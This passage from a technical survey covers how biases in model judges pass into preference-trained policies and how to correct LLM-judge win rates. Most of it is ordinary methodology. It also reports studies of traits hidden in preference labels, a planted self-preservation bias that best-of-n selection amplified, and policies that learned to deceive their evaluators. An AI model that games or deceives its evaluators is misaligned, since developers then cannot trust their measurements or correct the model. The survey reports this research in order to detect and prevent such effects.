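The policy can end up with a much stronger preference than the judge, because the best policy raises the judge's odds to the power 1/β. Here the judge favors the long answer by 1.5 to 1. If the reference model gives the long and short answers equally often, the best policy gives the long one 60% of the time at β = 1, 69% at β = 0.5 and 98% at β = 0.1. Most runs stop before reaching that limit, but they move toward it. An accuracy test can miss this bias completely, because neither verdict is wrong when the answers are equally good.

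The number of annotators also affects how much of their bias the trained model can pick up. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) splits each annotator's bias into a part shared by all annotators and a personal remainder. The policy isn't given the annotator's identity, so it can represent only the shared part. A crowd with varied biases therefore passes on roughly its average bias, but when one judge labels the whole dataset, all of its bias is shared and the policy can represent all of it.

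*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) sums up the usual view that human feedback is "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback is the reverse. This describes the noise fairly, but people share biases too. Ferrara and colleagues prove that labels alone can't reveal a shared bias. If every annotator favors long answers, the data look the same whether length makes answers better or the annotators merely like it, so the developer has to decide which it is.

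### Length and style

Policies trained on a judge's labels write longer answers, as Lee and colleagues found with summaries. But longer answers are sometimes better, so the added length could reflect quality as well as bias.

Ferrara and colleagues offer a way to separate the two. They used MultiPref, a public dataset in which 227 people made 30,847 judgments on 10,461 pairs of answers. Ordinary DPO made the policies' answers longer. Adding a term to the loss to absorb the annotators' preference for length removed about half of the lengthening without lowering the judged quality of the answers. The result held for models of 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. DPO also picked up the annotators' preference for Markdown formatting.

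These annotators were people, but DPO treats a model's labels the same way. The overtrained assistant in Constitutional AI learned its stock phrases of reassurance from AI feedback, which is direct evidence that a model judge can also pass on biases in style.

A policy can learn style as a shortcut even without a judge. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examined pairs in which a stronger model's answer is always preferred to a weaker model's. In the Qwen and Gemma pairs, the two models' answers differed so much in length that a policy could learn to favor the preferred answers from length alone. One set of Olmo 2 pairs differed little in length, but a simple classifier could still tell the two models' answers apart by style. Training on those pairs gave poor results, though the evidence that style was the cause is indirect.

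### A judge's preference for its own kind of text

Some judges overrate their own answers, and others underrate them. *UDA* (2025) compared judges' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers and found biases from −38% to +90% on ArenaHard. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) examined response style and post-training data as possible causes. Neither paper measured how much of this bias a trained model learns from the judge's verdicts.

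The effect is easier to establish when the reward is the judge's own log-probability for the answer. If the judge gives answer y the probability p_J(y), the policy's expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log p_J(y)\big] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_J) - H(\pi)$$

where H is the entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's answers are. Raising this reward pulls the policy toward text that the judge would write and also makes its answers less varied. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used this reward with judges built on the policy's own base model. The judges' scores correlated with the policy's own log-probabilities at 0.98 or higher, and training made the policy's text more typical of what it already wrote. Most judges in preference training give a verdict or a grade instead, so the result doesn't carry over directly.

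### Social and political leanings

Ferrara and colleagues signed each UltraFeedback answer with a first name that suggests a gender and a race. They then simulated 60 annotators, who on average favored each planted attribute by about 1.0 in log-odds. An annotator with exactly that bias would pick the favored kind of name 73% of the time when the answers were equally good. The policy used the favored and the other names equally often before training, but after DPO it used the favored kind with 96% probability.

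Political leanings can also pass through labels. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) trained pairs of models, one on mostly Democratic feedback and the other on mostly Republican feedback. In all three model families, the two models moved apart in the expected direction, and stronger preference updates moved them further. The contrast in feedback was deliberately extreme, and individual answers did not always follow the politics of the feedback. Chance may explain some of the difference between the models, but it would not explain the consistent political direction across runs. A judge with a steady political leaning would produce similarly one-sided labels.

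Other social biases come from pretraining, and preference training may barely change them. *Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues, 2025) measured which personality traits and jobs models associated with the speaker of a text in African American English or Standard American English. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's human comparisons with DPO and two other methods. The pattern of covert associations barely changed with any of the three methods, or with other preference datasets, more training or a Mistral model. Supervised fine-tuning beforehand made the associations even harder to change. When the texts had the same meaning, DPO changed the trait associations by an average of 0.175 without supervised fine-tuning and 0.053 with it.

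In this experiment, an old bias persisted, and no judge supplied the labels. The result suggests that a fair judge will not remove a bias that the training pairs never test for. An earlier study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), found that human feedback widened the gap between models' overt and covert stereotypes, because the models became better at hiding the covert ones.

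The judging format may affect how much bias passes to the trained model. Comparing two answers side by side usually makes a judge more accurate, but *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that this format also increases dialect bias. The paper did not test whether that bias affects later decisions or a trained policy.

A reward model can add a bias that was not in the judge's labels. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had ten reward models score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama ranked words about achievement and freedom higher than models built on Gemma did, and words about love and relationships lower. The difference appeared even when the researchers trained both kinds on identical preference data.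 They did not train policies with these reward models, so the effect on finished assistants is unknown.

### How training can amplify the policy's own bias

A judge can reinforce a bias in the policy without sharing it. Hahm and colleagues showed this with the policy described earlier, whose good answers kept mentioning "AI" while its bad answers did not. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers differed mainly in whether they mentioned "AI", it preferred the one that didn't 79.4% of the time, so the judge was not causing the bias.

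Even so, in 41.2% of the resulting pairs only the preferred answer contained the keyword "AI", and almost no pairs had it only in the rejected answer. A reward model trained on these pairs then preferred the "AI" version of otherwise similar answers 76.9% of the time. Preference training with either PPO or DPO raised the share of the policy's answers to the test prompts that mentioned "AI" from 19.4% to 100%. The win rate also rose, because the answers really had improved.

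Reward models that preferred answers without the keyword did not prevent this. Hahm and colleagues used four such public models to pick the best of several answers from the policy, and mentions of "AI" still became more common as the number of candidates grew, because the better answers contained them. When the researchers weakened the link between the keyword and quality, picking the best of 16 answers raised the share of answers with the keyword from 11.0% to 33.2%. When they removed the link, the share did not rise. The same method amplified nine other planted biases, including sexism, brand promotion and self-preservation.

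Policies without the planted link learned much less from the biased pairs. With reward models trained on those pairs, mentions of "AI" rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3 4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama 3.2 3B. Hahm and colleagues say it is an open question whether such links arise in ordinary training. There is some reason to expect weaker links, because Fulay and colleagues (2024), whom they cite, found political bias in reward models trained only on preferences for truthful answers.

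### Traits that pass without visible content

Anyone who knew what to look for could have found the biases described so far by reading the answers. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge can pass on a trait when the answers contain only numbers.

A neutral Qwen 2.5 7B policy wrote five number sequences for each prompt. A second copy of the model, the judge, computed the log-probability of each sequence twice, once under a system prompt about loving a certain animal and once under a neutral prompt. The sequence whose log-probability rose most under the animal prompt became the preferred answer, and the one whose log-probability rose least or fell most became the rejected answer. One policy was trained on these labels and another on the reversed labels, and each was then asked to pick its favorite from five animals. The table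 shows how much each policy's preference for the judge's animal shifted relative to a control policy. The last column is the difference between the two policies.

| Animal | Training | Normal labels | Reversed labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | DPO | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 |
| Cat | Supervised | +0.90 | −0.32 | 1.22 |
| Lion | DPO | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 |
| Lion | Supervised | +1.98 | −0.28 | 2.26 |
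| Panda | DPO | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 |
| Panda | Supervised | +1.04 | −0.31 | 1.35 |

DPO had a much larger effect than supervised training for cats and lions, but not for pandas. One likely reason is that DPO learns from the contrast between two sequences, while supervised training only imitates one. DPO also had up to 30,000 examples and supervised training only 10,000, so the comparison isn't quite fair. A second round of labeling and training increased the difference under supervised training and reduced it under DPO.

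The judging method was unusual because subtracting the neutral score removes nearly everything from the label except the effect of the animal prompt. Magistrali and colleagues also tried an ordinary judge, which read two sequences and picked the one it preferred. If the trait had passed on, the policy trained on normal labels would have favored the animal more than the policy trained on reversed labels. With a prompted judge, that happened on 0% of the test questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas, so the shift usually went in the opposite direction. With a judge fine-tuned to love the animal, it happened on 58% to 84% of the questions for lions and pandas, but on at most 2% for cats.

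### The same question in GRPO

Kim and Choi used the judge's whole score without subtracting a neutral one. Their policies, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, generated lists of numbers or invented words. The judge was the policy's own base model, with a preference for one animal added by a system prompt or fine-tuning. The reward was the log-probability that the judge assigned to the list. Each run lasted 80 steps and included a KL penalty.

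Reinforcement learning changes a policy in many ways unrelated to animals, so the researchers paired each run with another that had the same starting point and prompts but a judge that preferred a different animal. They then compared how the policies' preferences had changed in the two runs. The 48 settings combined two policies, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. In two settings, the policy produced too few valid lists to test.

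Seventeen of the 48 settings showed a transfer at a 5% false-discovery rate, meaning about one in twenty reported effects should be false. All 17 effects were in the judge's direction, but they were small. Typically, the relative likelihood of the two animals' names differed by about 7% between the paired runs. The animal the policy named when asked changed in only two of the 48 settings, and the evidence for those changes was weak.

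The researchers traced the effect to accidental features of the lists. The judges gave higher scores to invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and each animal prompt shifted the judge's preference for large or small numbers. Changing "You love" to "You hate" left most of the number preferences in place, so the animal's name mattered more than whether the prompt said "love" or "hate". When the researchers gave both runs the average of the two judges' scores in two settings, the transfer disappeared, although the policies moved as far from their starting point as before.

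Judges from the other model family showed no detectable transfer in any of the 46 usable settings. They also favored certain lists because of their animal, but these were mostly not the lists that would have changed the policy's preference. Larger judges, with 8 billion parameters, showed no detectable transfer even when they came from the policy's own family. Small effects could have gone undetected.

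Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the end of training, the policy's preference had shifted toward the judge's in 4 of 12 settings and away from it in 2. In forced-choice questions about its own manner, the policy's implied choices moved by at most about one percentage point.

### Why a larger β can strengthen a hidden bias

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, hid a bias in preference data by selecting pairs from SHP, a public dataset. They scored each pair by how much the system prompt "You really love owls" raised OLMo 2 1B's probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. They then trained the same model with DPO on 15,000 high-scoring pairs, without the owl prompt, and measured transfer by how often the model's short stories contained owls.

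At β = 0.02, the policy barely picked up the preference for owls. Raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened the preference, whether the researchers trained all the weights or only small added matrices (LoRA adapters). At β = 0.64, some or all of that gain disappeared. For each β, they reported the learning rate that gave the most owls while the stories stayed coherent, so the runs compared may differ in learning rate as well as β.

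The KL penalty can rule out many larger changes and still let a preference for owls spread, because it limits the total size of the change. Like the rare flaw in the previous section, this preference can spread at a modest KL divergence. The untrained model put owls in 0.5% of its stories, and raising that to 50% without changing anything else takes a divergence of only about 2 nats per story.

Feng and colleagues suggest that regularization favors the simplest change that fits the data. Memorizing thousands of unrelated pairs requires many separate adjustments, while a slight preference for owls helps fit all of them. Their other results are consistent with this explanation. After supervised training on number sequences from a cat-loving model, a model with a small LoRA adapter named cats as its favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% when they trained all the weights. Using more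 unique examples also strengthened the transfer. The explanation is still a hypothesis. The weaker effect at β = 0.64 suggests that a strong enough penalty does suppress the bias, but a developer can't assume that raising β will remove a hidden preference.

### How much the toy traits matter

The experiments on animal preferences show that preference labels can carry information that nobody would find by reading the answers. They are weak evidence that this happens to a harmful degree in ordinary training, because the judges had a strong, artificial preference, the strongest results used log-probabilities instead of verdicts, and the judge and the policy usually shared a base model. The effects with GRPO were also small.

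In real judging, ordinary answers differ plenty in quality, and those differences should outweigh most accidental signals. But real datasets can be much larger, and Feng and colleagues found stronger transfer with more data. The risk is probably greatest when a developer uses one model as both judge and policy and takes its log-probabilities as the reward. For most other projects, length and formatting deserve attention first, because their effects are larger and easier to measure.

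### Remedies

Using a judge from a different model family is a simple precaution against passing on hidden traits. Kim and Choi's results support it, though it reduces the risk without removing it. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that favored cats. The trained Qwen model then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, and the Llama model did so in a few percent, up from none. Changing families does little about biases that most judges share, such as a preference for longer answers. It may also replace one set of values with another, as the Llama and Gemma reward models suggest.

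**Balanced pairs.** Suppose a judge prefers the longer of two equally good answers in 6,000 of 10,000 pairs. Dropping 2,000 of those 6,000 at random leaves 4,000 pairs where the longer answer wins and 4,000 where the shorter one does, so length no longer predicts the label. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) balances its data by length this way to train reward models. In real data, some longer answers are better, so balancing also discards useful information.

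Hahm and colleagues saw a similar tradeoff when they repeatedly collected new pairs from the trained policy. By the fifth round, many of the pairs had "AI" in both answers, so the keyword was less useful for predicting the label. Mentions of "AI" then grew much more slowly during training, but so did the win rate.

A developer can try to limit answer length by subtracting a length penalty from the reward or by correcting the loss. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) tested a length penalty and R-DPO, which adds a length term to the DPO loss, in repeated rounds of training. Both shortened the answers only a little.

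A length penalty can shorten answers but cause other problems. It discourages careful qualifications as well as padding. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO and subtracted up to 8 points of reward per 100 tokens. The average answer fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the drop on TriviaQA. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published remedies for reward bias and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere. They recommend measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the trained policy's own answers.

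Ferrara and colleagues' correction leaves the reward alone and changes the DPO loss to

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w)-h(y_l)\,] + \theta\,(\delta_w-\delta_l)\big)$$

where δ is 1 if an answer has the unwanted attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and θ is the judge's bias, which the method learns during training. For the judge that picks the longer answer 60% of the time, θ = 0.41 explains the whole preference, and the policy has no reason to write longer answers. The correction removed 81% to 95% of the shift toward the favored names. It works only for attributes that the developer lists. When the researchers listed gender or race but not both, the other bias stayed, and the listed one shrank only partly. They tested the method on human and simulated annotators, so a developer should check it on a pilot run with the actual judge.

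**Human labels.** Mixing in a few human labels does little by itself. If people with no length bias label 10% of the pairs whose answers are equally good, the overall preference for the longer answer in those pairs falls only from 60% to 59%. At β = 0.1, the best policy would still multiply the longer answer's odds by 38 instead of 58. It is better to use the human labels to estimate the judge's bias and then correct all of its labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) combines a small set of human labels with a larger set from a model. Its two methods, DB-DPO and DIPO, gave better policies than mixing the two sets. The correction can only be as good as the human labels, and the MultiPref annotators also favored long answers. The developer should therefore give annotators explicit instructions about attributes such as length and check that they follow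 them.

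## Checking the trained model when the evaluator is also a model

After training, the developer must check whether the policy improved. Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so the evaluator is usually a language model, often the training judge itself or a closely related model. If the policy has learned to exploit an error that the judge and evaluator share, the evaluator scores the result as an improvement.

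The judge from the previous section picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. At β = 0.1, the best policy writes the long answer 98% of the time, while the reference model writes it half the time. When the same judge compares the two models, the policy's win rate is about 55%, although its answers are no better. The win rate would be 50% under an evaluator without the length bias.

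*DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a paper on automated report evaluation, warns that such circular judgments can arise by accident, through a shared underlying model or just a similar prompt.

### Preference leakage

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much evaluators favor models trained on data from a model related to the evaluator. It counted two models as related if they were the same model, if one was fine-tuned from the other or trained on its outputs, or if both belonged to one family, such as GPT.

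In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of a smaller model, the student, on each set of answers. The three large models then compared the students in pairs. If W(i, j) is the win rate that evaluator j gives to the student of model i, the leakage score for models i and j is

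$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W(i,i)-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i}+\frac{W(j,j)-\bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right], \qquad \bar W_i=\frac{W(i,i)+W(i,j)}{2}, \quad \bar W_j=\frac{W(j,j)+W(j,i)}{2}$$

Suppose each student has a win rate of 60% under its own evaluator and 40% under the other. Each student's average is 50%, and the win rate from its own evaluator is a fifth higher than that, so the score is 20%. The table shows the measured scores, averaged over Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

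| Models compared | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

All the large scores involve Gemini, so some of the effect may come from Gemini's preferences differing from those of the other two models. The score also uses no human verdicts. Two evaluators with identical biases would get a score of zero, so the low scores for GPT-4o and Llama don't show that either one is unbiased.

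The effect weakens as the relationship becomes more distant. These scores are for Mistral students.

| Relationship between data source and evaluator | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data source trained on the evaluator's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

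In all of these tests, the students imitated answers. When GPT-4o and Gemini supplied only preference labels for DPO, the score was 5.2%, equivalent to a student winning 53% of its comparisons when its own judge evaluates them and 47% when the other judge does. This setup is the closest match to ordinary judge-based training, and the bias is modest, but the result comes from one pair of judges and one small student. A developer whose judge also wrote some of the training answers should expect a larger bias.

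Leakage was highest for the smallest student models and on subjective tasks such as writing, and lowest in mathematics. It grew with the share of the evaluator's text in the training data, and no threshold separated safe mixtures from unsafe ones. It persisted on AlpacaEval 2.0, which reduces the effect of response length, with a score of 18.4% for GPT-4o and Gemini.

The evaluators were poor at recognizing their own students' answers, so favoritism based on recognition is an unlikely explanation. Style is a better one. In a later test, another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits, and the GPT-4o and Gemini score fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, leaving about half of the effect.

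### An early comparison of human and model labels

*The Paradox of Preference*, a workshop paper by Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024), is open to the same suspicion. They trained Zephyr-7B with DPO on GPT-4 Turbo's preferences and, in a separate run, on human preferences. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scored the answers out of 10, the policy trained on GPT-4 Turbo's labels got 6.994, the one trained on human labels got 6.722, and the starting model got 6.753.

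GPT-4 might have favored the policy trained on labels from GPT-4 Turbo, a related model. To check, three in-house annotators compared the two policies' answers to 160 prompts without knowing which policy wrote each answer. By majority vote, the policy trained on GPT-4 Turbo's labels won 63 comparisons, lost 46 and tied 51. The annotators agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.64.

People therefore preferred the same policy as GPT-4 did, but only slightly. If the policies were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 63 to 46 would arise by chance about one time in eight.

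Other results in the paper make it doubtful that GPT-4 Turbo's labels were better. When Devanathan and colleagues flipped half of the labels at random, which leaves no information about which answer was preferable, the gap remained, at 7.081 to 6.703. Tuning β raised the human-trained policy's score to 7.184, above that of the GPT-4 Turbo-trained policy, whose β they did not tune. With IPO, the human-trained policy scored higher, 5.484 against 5.125, though both fell far below the starting model. A blind human check guards against a biased evaluator, but it can't show whether a policy did better because of its labels, a luckier run or a better-suited β.

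### How many human labels a check needs

If an evaluator agrees with people on a share a of n randomly chosen pairs, the 95% interval for its true agreement is approximately

$$a \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

With 400 pairs and 75% agreement, the square root is 0.0217 and the margin is 4.2 points, so the interval runs from about 71% to 79%. Narrowing the margin to two points would take about 1,800 pairs.

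An evaluator that agrees well with human raters can still give misleading comparisons. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, had six models score 860 student essays on four topics. On a random sample, the models' average scores agreed well with those of trained raters (weighted kappa = 0.66). But the models' scores showed a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), while the raters' scores for all the essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The models had slightly overrated essays on one topic and underrated those on another. A correction based on 30 human-scored essays per topic removed the false finding.

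An evaluator can also miss a real improvement. In a simulation by Arawjo, a change to a system prompt made answers shorter and improved them by 1.5 points out of 25, but scores from a judge biased toward longer answers showed no improvement. Fifteen human labels per version were enough to recover an estimated gain of 1.4 points. Agreement measures how often an evaluator errs, but not which of two models the errors favor, which is what affects a comparison between them.

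### Correcting a win rate

Call a comparison a true win if people prefer the policy's answer and a true loss if they prefer the other one. Let θ be the policy's true win rate. The evaluator recognizes a share q₁ of true wins, its sensitivity, and a share q₀ of true losses, its specificity. It reports a win whenever it recognizes a true win or mistakes a true loss for one, so the observed win rate is

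$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Suppose the evaluator recognizes 80% of true wins and 70% of true losses. If the policy truly wins half of its comparisons, the observed rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55. Solving the equation for θ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_1+q_0-1} = \frac{0.55+0.70-1}{0.80+0.70-1} = 0.50$$

An apparent lead of five points therefore disappears. This evaluator overstates true win rates below 60% and understates those above it, so a policy with a true win rate of 80% would score only 70%.

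The formula comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges and add a confidence interval. With n comparisons by the evaluator, and human labels on m₁ true wins and m₀ true losses, the variance of the corrected win rate is approximately

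$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_1+q_0-1)^2}$$

Suppose the evaluator in the example compares 10,000 pairs, and people label a random 400 of them, finding 200 true wins and 200 true losses. The table compares four ways of estimating the win rate.

| Estimate | Win rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's verdicts, uncorrected | 55% | ±1.0 points |
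| Evaluator's verdicts, corrected with the formula | 50% | ±8.7 points |
| The 400 human labels alone | 50% | ±4.9 points |
| Human labels and evaluator combined | 50% | ±4.3 points |

The uncorrected estimate is the most precise, but it is the only biased one. The formula removes the bias but does worse than using the human labels alone, because dividing by 0.5 doubles every error. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and the true win rate is 50%, the formula beats the human labels alone only when the evaluator is right more than 85% of the time, even with unlimited verdicts. None of the seven judges that Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on chat answers, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on the easier AlpacaEval comparisons.

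The last row of the table uses prediction-powered inference, which starts from the human labels and adjusts them:

$$\hat\theta = \text{human win rate} + \lambda\,(\text{evaluator's rate on all pairs} - \text{evaluator's rate on labeled pairs})$$

If the evaluator reports more wins on the labeled pairs than on the whole set, the sample was probably a favorable one, and the adjustment lowers the estimate. The method chooses λ to minimize the variance. With ρ as the correlation between the evaluator's verdicts and people's, N pairs in total and m of them labeled, the result is about as precise as one from

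$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1-\rho^2(1-m/N)}$$

human labels. In the example ρ² is 0.25, so 10,000 verdicts from the evaluator are worth only about 130 extra human labels. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge with less than 0.2 not worth using.

### When the correction fails

A practical advantage of the Rogan-Gladen formula is that the developer can measure sensitivity and specificity once and reuse them for later policies without new human labels. This works only if the evaluator's error rates stay the same, and preference training may change them, since a policy may learn to write the kind of answer that the evaluator overrates. Suppose sensitivity stays at 80%, but specificity falls from 70% on an earlier policy's answers to 60% on the new policy's. If the new policy truly wins half the time, the evaluator reports a 60% win rate, and the formula with the old specificity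 leaves it at 60%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case of this. Two judges marked biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B as right or wrong. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the formula with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49. Mistral Large was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Prediction-powered estimates with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

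The formula also fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to nearly 1. The evaluator then reports a win almost as often for true losses as for true wins, and the denominator approaches zero. If sensitivity and specificity are both 55%, a one-point error in the observed win rate becomes a ten-point error in the estimate. An estimate below 0% or well above 100% suggests either this problem or error rates that no longer apply.

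For a single trained policy, it is usually better to label a new sample of its own comparisons and combine those labels with the evaluator's verdicts. Fiedler recommends reporting both error rates for each model anyway, because they show how much to trust any correction.

### A checking procedure

The table lists the checks in the order in which a developer would run them.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
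|---|---|---|
| Evaluator from another family | Wins that depend on the training judge's own taste | Biases that most models share |
| Blind human sample | Errors that models share | Small differences, and flaws that people like or overlook |
| Length-controlled comparison | Wins that come from writing more | Formatting, tone and false confidence |
| Capability tests | Lost knowledge or skill | Anything without a checkable answer |
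| Probes for the judge's known biases | Biases on the list that training amplified | Biases nobody thought to list |
| Second judge's labels on the same data | Traits that depend on the choice of judge | Biases that both judges have |

The **outside evaluator** should be a model that had no part in the training, which means it did not label pairs, write answers or supply data for fine-tuning the judge. It needs its own prompt and should see each pair in both orders. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) reports such a check, in which two judges that had supplied no training signal rescored three versions of Llama 3 8B on four benchmarks. The ranking by quality held in all eight combinations of judge and benchmark, and the ranking by win rate held in seven.

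Using two outside evaluators is better than using one. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that consistent differences in how generously judges score accounted for most of the variance in benchmark scores and did not shrink for more capable models. Rotating the evaluators across prompts cancels much of this effect at no extra cost per prompt. But a policy that has learned to deceive evaluators, as those trained against reasoning judges have, may fool several of them.

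The developer draws a random sample of the comparisons that the evaluator has already made, hides the models' names, shuffles the order and has people label them. Arawjo recommends at least thirty human labels per model to correct the evaluator's results, but detecting a difference of five points in win rate takes several hundred. The developer should settle the evaluator's prompt on other pairs first, because adjusting it after looking at the human labels makes the evaluator seem more accurate than it is. For factual questions, annotators should check the claims as well as say which answer they prefer.

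**Length control.** A simple way to control for length is to split the comparisons by the difference in length between the two answers. Suppose a policy wins 62% of 1,000 comparisons. It wins 68% of the 700 in which its answer is much longer, but only 48% of the 300 in which the lengths are similar. Most of the apparent improvement is then associated with longer answers. The human sample can be used to check whether the extra length is useful.

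**Capability tests.** As the experiments with weak judges showed, a policy can have a high win rate even as its benchmark accuracy falls. The policy and the reference model should answer the same questions, so that the developer can count those that only one of them gets right. If the policy loses 60 of 1,000 questions that the reference model got right and gains 35 others, its accuracy falls by 2.5 points. If training had made no difference, a change this large would happen by chance only about one time in seventy. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of questions would give a margin of error of more than four points, too wide to detect the loss.

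**Bias probes.** Before training, the developer records the judge's measured biases, such as a preference for lists or for agreeing with the user. After training, the developer counts how often each favored feature appears in the policy's answers and in the reference model's. Hidden traits are harder to find this way. In Kim and Choi's experiments, the changes common to both runs of a pair had a standard deviation 1.4 to 8.5 times the size of the trait's effect, so comparing one policy before and after training would usually have missed the trait.

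To test for leakage, the developer can compare two policies that differ only in their judge. A judge from another family labels the same answer pairs, and the developer trains a second policy on those labels from the same starting point with the same seeds. If the labels are soft and one judge is sharper, β needs rescaling. Each judge then compares the two policies. If judge A prefers its own policy 56% of the time and judge B prefers that policy 49% of the time, the leakage score is about 7%. Human verdicts on the same comparisons show which judge agrees more with people. This is the most expensive check because it needs another set of labels and another training run, but a subset of the data may be enough to reveal a large difference.

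### What to disclose

No settled standard exists for reporting such evaluations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency about draft guidance, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, complain that papers often name a judge only as "ChatGPT" or leave out parts of the prompt, which leaves many evaluations only partly reproducible. Their checklist and those of Arawjo and Fiedler cover the judge and the statistics but omit β and the KL divergence, which a report on preference training also needs.

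| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Judge | Exact version, provider, dates of use and sampling settings |
| Prompt | Full text with rubric and examples, and whether the judge saw both orders |
| Label format | Hard labels, soft labels or scores, with any rescaling and the treatment of ties |
| β | Value, training method, and whether the loss sums or averages log-ratios over tokens |
| KL divergence | Measured value per answer, and the prompts and number of samples behind it |
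| Seeds | Number of runs and the result of each, including failed ones |
| Evaluator | Version and prompt, and any relationship to the judge or to the models that wrote the training answers |
| Win rate | Raw and corrected values with intervals, sensitivity and specificity, and how the developer chose the human sample |

β alone doesn't determine how far a policy moves, so without the measured KL divergence a reader can't tell whether one judge produced a better policy than another or merely moved it further.

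Two companies can serve the same model with different numerical precision or context limits, so NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluators, recommends recording the provider. It also recommends keeping full logs of the judge's verdicts and notes that outputs can vary even at temperature 0. Companies sometimes change or withdraw a model without notice, and the stored verdicts are then the only way for others to examine what the policy learned from.
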